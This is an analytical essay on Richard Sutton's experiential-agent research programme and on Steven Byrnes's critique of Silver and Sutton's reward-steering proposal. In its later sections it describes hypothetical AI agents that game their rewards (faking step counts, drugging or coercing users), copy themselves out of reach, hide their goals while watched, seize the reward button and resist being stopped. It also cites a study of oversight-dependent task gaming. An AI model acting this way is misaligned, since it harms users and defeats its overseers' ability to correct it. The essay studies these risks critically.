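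Restrictions on AI can also either concentrate power or spread it. A pause that applied equally to all the leading companies would give smaller ones time to catch up, but a pause that applied to only half of them would let the other half pull further ahead. Slowing progress in computer hardware might reduce the advantage of the companies that can buy the most of it, but a system of licences that only those companies could afford would protect them. Sutton groups pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power together because he thinks fear drives all of them. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent any force from becoming dominant would have to ask who would gain power from each restriction, and might support some of them.

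## How the agents Sutton plans to build would learn and get their goals

The AIs that Sutton hopes people will cooperate with do not exist yet, but he has described in some detail how he would build them. His design is based on a lesson he draws from 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building what they know about a problem into their programs. This helps at first, and they enjoy doing it, but progress levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a more general method that makes better use of ever cheaper computing power.

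### Why Sutton leaves human knowledge out

Sutton concludes from the history of AI that researchers should build into agents only general methods for acquiring knowledge, above all search and learning. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", he writes, instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned what to look for replaced programs that searched for edges.

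These examples support learning over hand-written rules more strongly than they support experience over human data. The speech and vision systems learned from huge training sets, which people had to collect and often label. Only the games show programs doing better without human examples, and programs can easily practice games without limit. Sutton does not claim that human knowledge is necessarily harmful. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, but that people who are fond of what they already know have tended to dismiss learning.

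Sutton and his students also doubt that anyone could build enough knowledge into an agent in advance. Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which Amii, announcing a talk that Javed gave in March 2023, defines as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Sutton finds this obvious, because the world contains other agents whose minds are as complex as the agent's own. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. For example, someone who starts a new job has to learn what their clients and colleagues like, which no school could have taught them. More computing power may not remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a setting in which an agent faces this limit whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment.

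An agent's body can change too. Javed gave Sequoia Capital the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. A system that stopped learning at release could not recover this way.

The big world hypothesis is a strong argument for continual learning but a much weaker one for starting without human knowledge, since the new employee still benefits from having gone to school. Sutton also expects the makers of intelligent robots to copy an experienced robot instead of training each new one from scratch. Most of his agents would therefore start out knowing a great deal, but they would get that knowledge from earlier agents and not directly from people.

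### The Alberta Plan

Sutton and his University of Alberta colleagues Bowling and Pilarski turned these ideas into a research programme. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) describes twelve steps for the following five to ten years. The plan "expends no effort trying to capture domain knowledge", according to Czech Technical University's *Richard Sutton presents 49th Prague Computer Science Seminar*. It also requires temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. There is no training period, and if the agent learns or plans at all, it does so at every time step.

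Many of the steps concern features, which are signals inside the agent that represent aspects of its situation, such as "there is a branch above me".

| Steps | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Make a network learn continually from examples, first with fixed features and then with features it finds itself |
| 3–6 | Extend this to an agent that predicts and controls an endless stream of signals |
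| 7–9 | Add a learned model of the world, plan with it, and assemble a first, weak prototype |
| 10–11 | Let the agent pose its own subproblems and form abstractions, ending with the OaK design |
| 12 | Use such an agent to amplify the intelligence of a person or another agent |

Sutton and his colleagues ordered the steps so that they would meet each difficulty early, in the simplest setting where it arises, and deal with it fully there. They also say that people can start at any step and that the last steps will probably change a lot.

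The agent has the four parts that Sutton described to Patel: perception, a policy, a value function and a transition model. Perception, the policy and the value function must finish their computations at every step, because the world keeps changing. Planning with the transition model is slower and runs in the background. In the meantime, the policy can choose an action that commits the agent to little, as a chess player might while working out what she wants to play.

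### From features to plans

OaK (Options and Knowledge) is the plan's eleventh step and the design Sutton now talks about most. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as "climb until you reach the branch". Knowledge here is what the agent expects to happen if it follows an option to the end. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives the official outline, in which the agent constructs a feature, poses a subproblem based on it, learns an option that solves the subproblem, learns a model of that option, and plans with the model.

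Suppose that the squirrel from the first section has formed the feature "on the branch above the feeder", and that this feature ranks high among those it finds useful. It sets itself the subproblem of getting there. Sutton and his colleagues want subproblems to respect the ordinary reward, so the squirrel does not try to reach the branch at any price. In simplified form, it tries to maximise:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + b·f

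The r terms are the rewards the squirrel collects on the way, f is 1 if it is on the branch when it stops and 0 otherwise, and b is a bonus for succeeding. If the bonus is 5 and climbing the trunk gives a reward of −1, that route scores 4. A quicker route along the fence passes a dog and gives a reward of −8, so it scores −3. The squirrel therefore learns to climb the trunk, though it might well have taken the fence if it cared only about reaching the branch.

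The squirrel then learns a model of the option, roughly "if I climb from here, I end up on the branch and lose 1 unit of reward". This makes planning much easier, because from the far side of the garden the squirrel can plan a few large steps (cross the lawn, climb, drop onto the feeder) instead of hundreds of paw movements. Sutton's usual human example is a flight from one city to another, which nobody plans muscle by muscle. Hu Hanyan (胡含嫣, 2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton finds it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. Sutton thinks a proper one should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

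OaK also continually assesses how useful everything is. If an option's model never helps in planning, the agent deletes the model, the option and the subproblem, then tries another feature. It builds new features from useful ones, so its ideas can grow more abstract for as long as it has the computing power. In his May 2026 lecture, according to The Tech, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described the problems it seemed to be setting itself, such as getting a toy to make its sound again. He thinks such play is central to intelligence. Nobody could build in all the subproblems a baby might pose, so the agent has to invent its own.

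### Learning without forgetting

All of this requires a network that can keep learning for years without the two failures mentioned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity (the ability to learn anything new). Sutton has a separate remedy for each.

Against forgetting, he wants every weight in the network to have its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. The Alberta Plan starts from this rule:

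new wᵢ = wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) xᵢ

Here wᵢ is one of the weights, xᵢ is the input it multiplies, y is the network's output, y* is the correct output, and αᵢ is that weight's step size. Suppose the error is 2 and the input is 1. A weight with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while one with a step size of 0.001 moves by only 0.002 and so stays close to its learned value. Most networks today use one overall setting, which an expert chooses. Sutton wants the agent to learn the step sizes itself, and he published a method for this in 1992. It raises a weight's step size when successive errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction, and lowers it when they push the weight back and forth. In a mature network most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that need changing.

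Sutton's group developed continual backpropagation to counter loss of plasticity. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. A network starts with random weights, and Sutton thinks this early variety lets it find useful features, but training gradually uses the variety up. Continual backpropagation makes one small change to the standard procedure by occasionally giving new random weights to a unit that the network hardly uses.

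Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the evidence in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell photographs of two things apart, such as two kinds of animal. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. With continual backpropagation, the network kept learning new tasks well. They found a similar decline, and a similar benefit from continual backpropagation, in a simulated ant robot that had to keep walking as the floor's friction changed.

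The experiment shows that the problem is real and that a simple change can fix it in networks of that size. But it measured how well the network learned each new task, not whether it remembered the old ones. Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable depends on the step sizes, and he told Sequoia Capital that he aims to combine the two remedies well in the next couple of years. Javed added that nobody could just switch on the new algorithms in an existing language model, which would have to train with them from the start because it has to learn how to learn as well as what to say.

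### What exists so far

In his 2025 lecture on OaK, Sutton listed eight things the agent must do in parallel and marked his progress on each. According to a summary by the blogger galtay, some parts seemed done, and others would be done if continual deep learning worked. Some seemed easy but had to wait for the rest, and for the remainder Sutton had lots of ideas but no specific proposal. In 2022, he and his colleagues had written that they understood the learning of value functions and policies best and perception perhaps least.

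Little had changed by 2026. In May, Sutton told his audience that he could not show them large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because reliable continual learning was still lacking. In August he told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that somebody might find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which Patel had brought up the year before, is a counterexample, since it learned a model of each game it played and used that model to search for moves. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend.

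Hu reports that in July 2026 Sutton thought general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 more years. The Alberta Plan was meant to cover 5 to 10 years from 2022. Four years later, its second step was still unfinished. Sutton considers that step almost the most important because it makes everything else possible.

### Whether language models can discover anything

Sutton made his most careful case against today's AI in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026. He began with an old joke about a reviewer who says a researcher's work is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this describes generative AI, meaning systems that learn from examples to produce similar text, images or video. In his view, their output is good when it stays close to the examples, but it becomes novel only by departing from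 them at random, and then it is no longer good.

Sutton says that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the best. Evolution, science, and reinforcement learning all work this way. A generative model produces plenty of variations, but he says its training gives it no way to judge them when it runs, so a good idea "flickers away and is lost". A person can judge them instead, for example by choosing the best of ten pictures. Variations can also be evaluated against a clear goal, and Sutton credited several systems that have one with true discovery, including AlphaProof in mathematics and the coding tool Claude Code.

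So he was not saying that language models can never discover anything. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that a language model can be part of a discovery system once developers add search, a proof checker or reinforcement learning. Nearly all leading language models now have some of these, so the criticism applies to few of them.

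Even for those, the argument is overstated. A network that has learned the rules of arithmetic can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, producing a novel and good answer without random guessing. Patel had also told Sutton that a model working on a mathematical problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again. A model that does this is evaluating its work as it runs, though not always reliably.

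By late 2026, AI had for several years been producing mathematics that was clearly new and good. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in December 2023, a language model wrote short programs, an evaluator ran and scored them, and the system gave the best ones back to the model to improve. For one version of the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose with no three in a line, FunSearch found a larger set than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. Both systems test variations automatically and keep the best, as Sutton says discovery requires, but the variations come from language models.

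Sutton's view allows for these results, because he has long treated mathematics as a special case. In mathematics and Go, as he told Sequoia Capital, the rules determine what each move does, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. The results are harder to reconcile with his claim at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, as reported by Jin, that current models mainly repeat human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge on their own. In the same talk, he cited AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works.

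Answers in mathematics are unusually easy for people and programs to check, but a proof checker that can confirm a new construction gives little help in thinking of one. Sutton says that variation is always partly informed and partly blind, since a good scientist doesn't choose theories at random. In a language model, much of the informed part presumably comes from the mathematics people have written down. If so, these discoveries are evidence for combining human text with trial and error. They are weaker evidence about fields where testing is slow or expensive, such as medicine, where a single trial can take years.

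### Whether experience will displace language models

Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to outperform language models eventually, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. He thinks language models follow the lesson in owing their success to enormous computation but go against it in depending on human writing. He said in July 2026 that the industry had used up much of the good material. At MIT he was less definite, saying that "we just have to see" whether another approach supersedes them.

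Patel agreed with Sutton that most future computing power will go into learning from experience, but he did not see why developers shouldn't begin with a language model and continue from there. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that people get locked into that approach.

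In an October 2025 follow-up essay, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. His best evidence came from Sutton's favourite example. AlphaGo first learned from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero, which used none, became even stronger. This suggests that human examples were no longer useful at that scale, rather than that they did much harm. Patel also expected that if language models reached general intelligence first, the successors they built would probably follow Sutton's vision.

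Events since then fit Patel's view somewhat better. In December 2026 the strongest AI systems available to the public were still language models, further trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Developers have made more use of learning from experience without giving up human text. Javed accepts that if they also solve continual learning, they could use it to train new language models. The result would satisfy much of what Sutton asks for. Javed thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to pursue an approach that gives worse results before it gives better ones. That may be true of any one company, but it is a claim about business, and the situation could change quickly if a small competitor showed that the approach had promise.

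Another difficulty for Sutton is that experience takes time and money to gather. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, while a robot or a business assistant has to learn in real time from a single run of experience, and some of its mistakes will be expensive. Sutton answers that a digital agent has to learn something only once, because its makers can then copy the agent. He told Patel that copying would matter much more than learning from people. Copying would help, but the first agent would still have to gather the experience, and a language model can skip much of that by reading. Sutton also conceded that the bitter lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

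### Where the goals come from

An OaK agent would get its ultimate goal from its reward, which comes from outside the agent. When Patel asked what the reward for a general agent should be, Sutton said that "the reward function is arbitrary". In context, this means the same machinery can pursue any reward, not that all rewards would turn out equally well. For an animal, he suggested avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, and he would add something for understanding the environment better. He also accepts the reward hypothesis, which galtay quotes from the lecture. Under this hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number.

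If the hypothesis is true, a designer could in principle give an agent humane goals by finding the right numerical reward. OaK includes no method for finding it. Sutton and his former student David Silver have separately proposed letting users guide an agent's reward.

The agent chooses its own subproblems, and Hu reports that Sutton wants to give it complete control over defining them. The subproblems still serve the reward, since the agent drops any that do not help it plan, but they can lead to behavior people don't want. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse and earns reward for every order it ships may form the feature "conveyor running" and notice that stoppages reduce its reward. It may then become very good at keeping the conveyor going, even when a worker wants to stop it, although nobody gave it that goal. Because each subproblem takes the ordinary reward into account, a designer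 could discourage this behavior with a large enough penalty, provided she had thought of it beforehand.

The agent also keeps changing its subproblems. An inspector who found nothing wrong with it in January would know much less about it by June, after it had discarded some of its aims and invented others. A language model with fixed weights can also behave badly, but people go on using the same model they tested.

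Sutton's engineering is slightly at odds with his politics. He objects to forcing human goals on AIs, yet at the end of his June 2026 speech he said that AI can become fully autonomous only with "an explicit provided goal", and urged people to share their goals with AI scientists. He could say that sharing a goal with a colleague is different from imposing one, but the difference is hard to see when the agent starts with no goals.

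### How far the succession view shapes the design

None of the twelve steps in the Alberta Plan concerns keeping an agent under control, choosing a good reward or checking what the agent has come to want. The Alberta Plan acknowledges on its opening page that every powerful technology could be abused, then states a conviction that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will "overall be good for the world". The official abstract of the OaK lecture and galtay's list of the eight parallel tasks do not mention safety either. The nearest thing to a safety goal is probably an ambition Sutton described to Sequoia Capital, to build a mind that keeps itself coherent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". But that concerns whether the agent's knowledge stays correct, and an agent could stay coherent in this way and still have terrible aims.

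Sutton and his colleagues intend to build long-lived agents that pursue reward for themselves, but their plan has no step on how such an agent gets its aims. They say that they are not concerned with immediate applications, and a plan for basic research can reasonably leave some things to others. But how an agent gets its aims is part of the basic science, and someone who worried about control would probably have included it.

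Sutton has publicly linked the research to succession. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) quotes him comparing the plan's goal to the rise of life on Earth, as the point where life can make more life "through design", an idea he later called the Age of Design. In 2023 he announced a non-profit group, OpenMind Research, to carry out the plan. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) quotes him describing an old human ambition to "create new beings that are as intelligent and powerful as we are now". He contrasted the "Agent AI" he wanted with the "Tool AI" then attracting attention. According to galtay, he opened the OaK lecture by saying that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world.

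These statements show what Sutton thinks the work is for, but not that his views on succession determined how the agent learns. The dates suggest otherwise. Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988 and his method for learning step sizes in 1992, and he and two colleagues introduced options in 1999, all long before his known statements on succession. He may have held the view privately for decades, but there are also ordinary scientific reasons for the methods, and other researchers use them without sharing his hopes.

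Sutton's reason for leaving human knowledge out of an agent does not apply to human values, although he uses the same word in criticising research methods and views of succession. In "The Bitter Lesson" he criticises a "human-centric approach" to research, and he told Patel that the usual way of thinking about succession is human-centric too. He leaves out human knowledge because it stops helping as computers get faster, but faster computers do not settle what an agent's reward should be. Somebody has to choose the reward, and they could base it on human values.

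Someone who dreaded succession could still build an OaK agent and reward it for serving people, and the researcher quoted in Vox welcomed succession but hoped for a successor trained on human text. Sutton's view of succession has probably influenced what his plans omit more than the learning methods they contain. If he expected powerful agents with the wrong aims to be a disaster, he would have a strong reason to work on the reward before he finished the rest.

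## Silver and Sutton's plan for steering agents by reward, and Byrnes's objection

Sutton wrote one proposal for choosing an agent's reward with his former student David Silver. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience and sketches a way for users to steer such agents. Steven Byrnes replied in April 2025 that agents built this way would not care whether their users lived or died.

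### Rewards that come from the world

Developers often train language models on human judgments, in which an expert scores a model's answer or picks the better of two. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the expert scores the answer before anyone has acted on it and seen the result. Similarly, a cook who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste until someone eats it. They think prejudgement limits what an agent can achieve, since the agent gets no credit for a strategy that is better than the expert realises.

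Silver and Sutton would replace these judgments with grounded rewards, which are signals from the agent's environment. An agent looking for a stronger material could be rewarded for measured tensile strength, and one working on global warming could be rewarded for lower carbon dioxide levels. A person's report also counts as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how bad a headache is after a change of medicine. People would therefore still help determine the reward, but by reporting results instead of approving plans.

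Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that one such signal might be enough to make an agent broadly intelligent, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world. An agent rewarded only for a shop's profit would still have to learn about suppliers, customers and tax law. But Silver and Sutton accept that an agent with a single fixed signal would be of little use to people who want different things from it. So they aim for something harder, an AI that users can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour they want.

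### How users would adjust the reward

Under the plan, a second neural network calculates the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If a user asks the agent to improve his fitness, the network might combine his heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. If he asks for help with Spanish, it might use his exam results. Users can also say how satisfied they are, and the system uses their answers to adjust which signals count and by how much.

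Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, which one can write as:

lower level: π(w) = the policy that earns the most reward under R(w)

upper level: choose w to get the best user feedback on π(w)

Here w stands for the settings of the reward network, R(w) for the reward it gives with those settings, and π(w) for the behaviour the agent learns as a result. The agent does ordinary reinforcement learning at the lower level, where data is plentiful because a fitness tracker can produce thousands of readings a day. The system needs only an occasional comment from the user at the upper level, so a little human data can guide a lot of learning.

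In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's real objective, and the measured signals as an intermediate reward that the agent constructs to earn good feedback. Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are quite equivalent, and the difference could matter. If separate machinery adjusts the reward, the agent may have no particular interest in what the user says, whereas an agent that seeks good feedback has a reason to influence the user as well as to serve him.

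Silver and Sutton present this as one of several possible approaches, and they acknowledge that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They also see three safety benefits.

The first is that an experiential agent can adapt. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change course. But it would change course only if people's distress reduced its reward, and the skills it uses to work around broken hardware might also help it work around an off switch.

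The second benefit, and the one Byrnes attacks, is that people can correct a bad reward step by step. Silver and Sutton suggest that, in the case of the paperclip maximiser, the system could change the reward at the first signs of human concern, long before the paperclips had used up the Earth. They compare this to people revising the targets they set each other when somebody starts to game them, and add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

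The third is that experiments in the physical world take time, so AI that depends on them cannot improve overnight. That seems right for AI that develops drugs, which need trials on patients. It is less reassuring for agents that learn mostly inside computers, such as those that write software or design other AIs, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to do a great deal there.

### Steerable agents and Sutton's politics

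If a user can direct an agent towards any behaviour, the agent is under human control in the ordinary sense. Yet Sutton objects to forcing human goals on AIs. He presented this paper and his Age of Design together in his 2025 talk for Amii, so he seems to have felt no conflict between them.

Sutton could say that control in the paper is decentralised, since each user steers his own agent and no government or company decides what all the agents should want. That fits his dislike of central authority, but it doesn't answer his other complaint, that people who control powerful AIs treat them as slaves. That complaint applies however many masters there are. A user who can rewrite what his agent wants also has more power over it than a master has over a slave, because the slave keeps her own wishes.

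Sutton might also regard these agents as tools, like the self-driving cars he was willing to restrict. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which the agents learn throughout their lives, act independently and come to surpass people in many fields. They sound a lot like the successors he describes elsewhere. A more mundane explanation is that steerability mattered more to Silver, his co-author, who defended the idea at greater length on a DeepMind podcast.

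The paper narrows the dispute between Sutton and his critics, because in it he accepts that designers should try to get agents to do what people want and proposes a way to do it. Byrnes shares that aim, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AIs will probably be reinforcement learners, not language models, but he objects to the reward they propose.

### A fitness coach that cheats

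Silver and Sutton give no formula for their fitness example, but a simple one is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the network settles on:

reward = steps / 10,000 + hours slept / 8

With honest coaching, the user walks 9,000 steps and sleeps seven hours, so the agent earns 0.9 + 0.875 = 1.775. The agent then finds that it can have his step counter attached to a paint shaker. The counter records 60,000 steps although he has taken no exercise. He still sleeps seven hours, so the agent earns 6 + 0.875 = 6.875, nearly four times as much as before.

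This is specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. It happens in existing systems. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent piled up points by going round in circles, on fire, instead of finishing the race. A coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests may replace the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes suggested the paint shaker, along with some nastier ways for a fitness coach to raise its score. With invented figures, they compare like this:

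| What the agent does | Steps recorded | Hours slept | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user honestly | 9,000 | 7 | 1.775 |
| Drugs him so that he sleeps longer | 5,000 | 14 | 2.25 |
| Forces him to march for most of the day | 40,000 | 5 | 4.625 |
| Attaches his step counter to a shaking machine | 60,000 | 7 | 6.875 |

Honest coaching earns the agent the least reward, and an agent with a longer-term goal has even more room to misbehave. Byrnes imagines one that has five years to teach somebody Spanish. It might copy itself, earn or steal as much money as it could in case the money proved useful, and finally bribe or threaten whoever marked the exam.

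Silver and Sutton would answer that the user can complain. Suppose he finds the counter on the machine and says he is unhappy, and the network responds by ignoring any steps above 12,000 a day. The trick now earns 1.2 + 0.875 = 2.075, which is less than before but still more than honest coaching. After another complaint, the network counts only steps taken while the user's heart rate is raised. The trick then earns nothing for steps, and its total falls to 0.875. Honest coaching now earns more if the user's own walking is brisk enough to count.

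This is an advantage over a fixed formula, which would have kept rewarding the shaking machine. The repair worked because the user could see what was wrong and was free to say so. It did not fix the forced march, which also raises his heart rate. Even with the limit on steps, the march earns 1.2 + 0.625 = 1.825, slightly more than honest coaching. The user would certainly complain about the march if he could, so the system increasingly depends on his feedback being honest and well informed.

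Suppose, then, that the designer goes back to the original formula and adds ten times the user's satisfaction, measured from −1 to 1. Honest coaching leaves him at 0.8 and now earns 1.775 + 8 = 9.775. If the agent uses the shaking machine and he never finds out, he is just as satisfied, and the agent earns 6.875 + 8 = 14.875. If he does find out, his satisfaction drops to −1 and the agent gets 6.875 − 10 = −3.125. When q is the chance that he finds out, cheating pays on average if:

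14.875 − 18q > 9.775

That holds whenever q is below about 28 percent. If the designer counted satisfaction a hundred times instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. But an agent that could force the user to report complete satisfaction would then gain an extra 20 points by doing so, instead of 2.

So feedback can fix only the faults that the user notices and can report, and it becomes useless if the agent controls what he says.

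Byrnes makes the same point about the two levels of optimisation, arguing that a clever way of choosing among rewards doesn't help if every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. He pictures a user with "good" and "bad" buttons, and a system that uses them to choose among rewards built from, say, a hundred measurements. He calls the whole range of rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". On the podcast, Silver had said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would stop making paperclips as soon as it noticed people's distress, though he added that he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent might do better by altering the people until they showed fewer signs of distress.

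Byrnes admits that he may have misread the plan, which Silver and Sutton describe only briefly. A neural network that processes the user's conversations could also evaluate an agent much more subtly than a formula with a hundred weights. It might learn that users forced to march at gunpoint are not satisfied, even if they say they are. Byrnes thinks that extra learning inside the reward changes how agents game it but doesn't stop them, and he invites anyone to write down a reward for supporting human well-being so that he can explain how an agent would game it. This is a fair challenge to people who say they know how to build such agents. The loopholes he has found in proposals so far don't prove that every possible reward has one, and he doesn't claim that they do.

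### When the value function and the reward part ways

A second problem would remain even if the reward were perfect, because an agent considering a plan has to rely on its value function, which only predicts the reward the plan will bring. Temporal-difference learning keeps correcting that prediction in situations the agent has met, but the prediction may be badly wrong in a new kind of situation. Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent has learned to value something that accompanied reward in training but doesn't elsewhere.

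Byrnes thinks people provide the clearest example. He regards the human brain as a reinforcement learner whose built-in rewards include pleasure. An addictive drug would give a lot of pleasure, yet many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicts. Their value function determines what they do, and it assigns the drug a low value even though the reward would be high. Some people also change the reward itself, such as alcoholics who take disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant.

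Most people would call that wise, but it is a worrying precedent for anyone trying to design an agent through its reward, because it means a capable agent may reject the reward it was supposed to pursue and try to change it.

Suppose the fitness coach considers copying itself to a computer that its makers can't reach, so that nobody can interrupt its work. Its makers would give this a reward of −50. The agent has never done anything like it, but users have always been happy when its coaching was uninterrupted, so it predicts +8 and makes the copy. If the penalty arrives and no further reward follows, the prediction error is −50 − 8 = −58, which should teach the agent never to do it again. But by then the copy exists, and the makers may be unable to give it the penalty.

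Continual learning helps with this problem in everyday cases, which is a point in favour of Sutton's agents. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning, because once the agent tries the mistaken plan, the situation is no longer new to it and its prediction improves. He sees two important exceptions. One is an action that nobody can undo, such as escaping or editing the reward. The other is something the agent deliberately avoids. If it never takes a drug, for example, it will never find out that its prediction about the drug was wrong.

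A commenter pressed Byrnes on questions that experience would never settle. A person may conclude that conscious software deserves as much concern as human beings, or that it deserves none, and neither conclusion brings pleasure or pain by itself. Two agents with the same history of rewards might therefore want very different things once they were powerful enough to reshape the world. Byrnes agreed that a subtle difference in values might matter a great deal. But he thought Silver and Sutton's plan wouldn't even prevent agents from plotting against people and seizing power, so he had concentrated on that problem.

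### Correcting an agent that expects correction

Developers manage both problems today by correcting an agent whenever it misbehaves. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time, and will produce impressive products and large profits, until an agent plans well enough to expect the correction. If it wants something its developers would object to, it can then hide this, behave well while they are watching, and meanwhile collect money or copy itself.

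The most capable agents could then be the ones that developers know least about. An early agent's clumsy attempt to deceive them would be a valuable warning. But developers following the usual routine would treat it as one more fault to correct. They might train it away, consider the problem solved, and move on to a more capable agent. Byrnes compares this to owning slaves, which could be profitable for a long time before a revolt.

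There is already some evidence that AI systems take oversight into account. *why do models task game*, a study of several language models on the Alignment Forum, reports that how likely DeepSeek v4 Pro is to game a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earns points. The calculation about the shaking machine involves similar considerations. Gaming a test is very different from resisting shutdown, but the finding makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a system would behave differently when it expected to get away with something.

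### Knowing about people and caring about them

Byrnes thinks people misunderstand where human kindness comes from when they hope that an agent will come to treat us well simply by living among us and learning what we want. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed waiting in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to ice cream, and that nobody minds his standing there. These facts give her a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream.

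The same is true of facts about feelings. A hunter may understand what a deer fears and use that knowledge to kill it. Most people react differently to other people because inborn social drives make them want to fit in and be liked, and make another person's suffering unpleasant to watch. In Byrnes's terms, these drives are part of the human reward function. An agent rewarded for its user's steps and sleep has no such drives. It could become an expert on the user's feelings and value that knowledge only as a means of getting more steps.

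Byrnes also warns against inferring too much from good behaviour. An agent that finds honesty serves its interests in 95 situations out of 100 may learn to recognise the other five and be dishonest in those. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach empathy to psychopaths and mostly taught them to fake it better.

Present-day chatbots may seem to be a counterexample, since they are usually polite and often appear kind. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence about chatbots, and attributes their behavior to the way they learn from text. Training makes a language model more likely to write what the human author wrote, so it directly imitates the behavior it observes in people, and learns ordinary decency the same way it learns grammar.

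An experiential agent doesn't learn this way. A robot that watches a nurse comfort a patient sees her movements from the outside, and its learning method doesn't turn what it sees into movements of its own arms. It would have to want to imitate her. Byrnes points out that people are also selective about whom they imitate. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

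This part of his argument is strongest against the agents Sutton most wants, which would start with no human text. It has less force against a language model that keeps learning from experience after its first training, which is closer to what developers have built so far. Silver and Sutton don't rule out such a mixture. AlphaProof, the mathematics program they cite as an example of progress, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Even so, the more of an agent's behaviour comes from reward, the less one can rely on what it learned from human writing.

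### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter in the discussion objected that agents would have to stop gaming their rewards before they could become very capable. AlphaZero learned from games with unambiguous winners, so it could not game its reward. But if a company set a million AI agents to work on research and they learned to write papers that looked impressive but were wrong, the company would make no progress until it solved that problem. The solution might also help make the agents safe.

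Byrnes answered that a company could get useful work out of an agent without solving it. The owner could keep a reward button, tell the agent to earn a billion dollars without doing anything shady, and press the button only after the money had been in his account for a while and he had checked where it came from. Byrnes likens this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then making them work for the next one. The arrangement would get results until the agent found a way to take the button.

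He thinks the button would be much less useful for alignment research, since the agent would be working to convince its owner that it had a solution, and wrong answers in that field have convinced clever people before. The commenter disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, so people could safely hand over much of the research. The disagreement matters beyond Silver and Sutton's plan because several AI companies hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem. Both men have a point, because how easily an answer can be checked depends greatly on the kind of work. A person can test whether an umbrella keeps him dry without knowing how to make one, but nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent agent is trustworthy by giving it the chance to take over.

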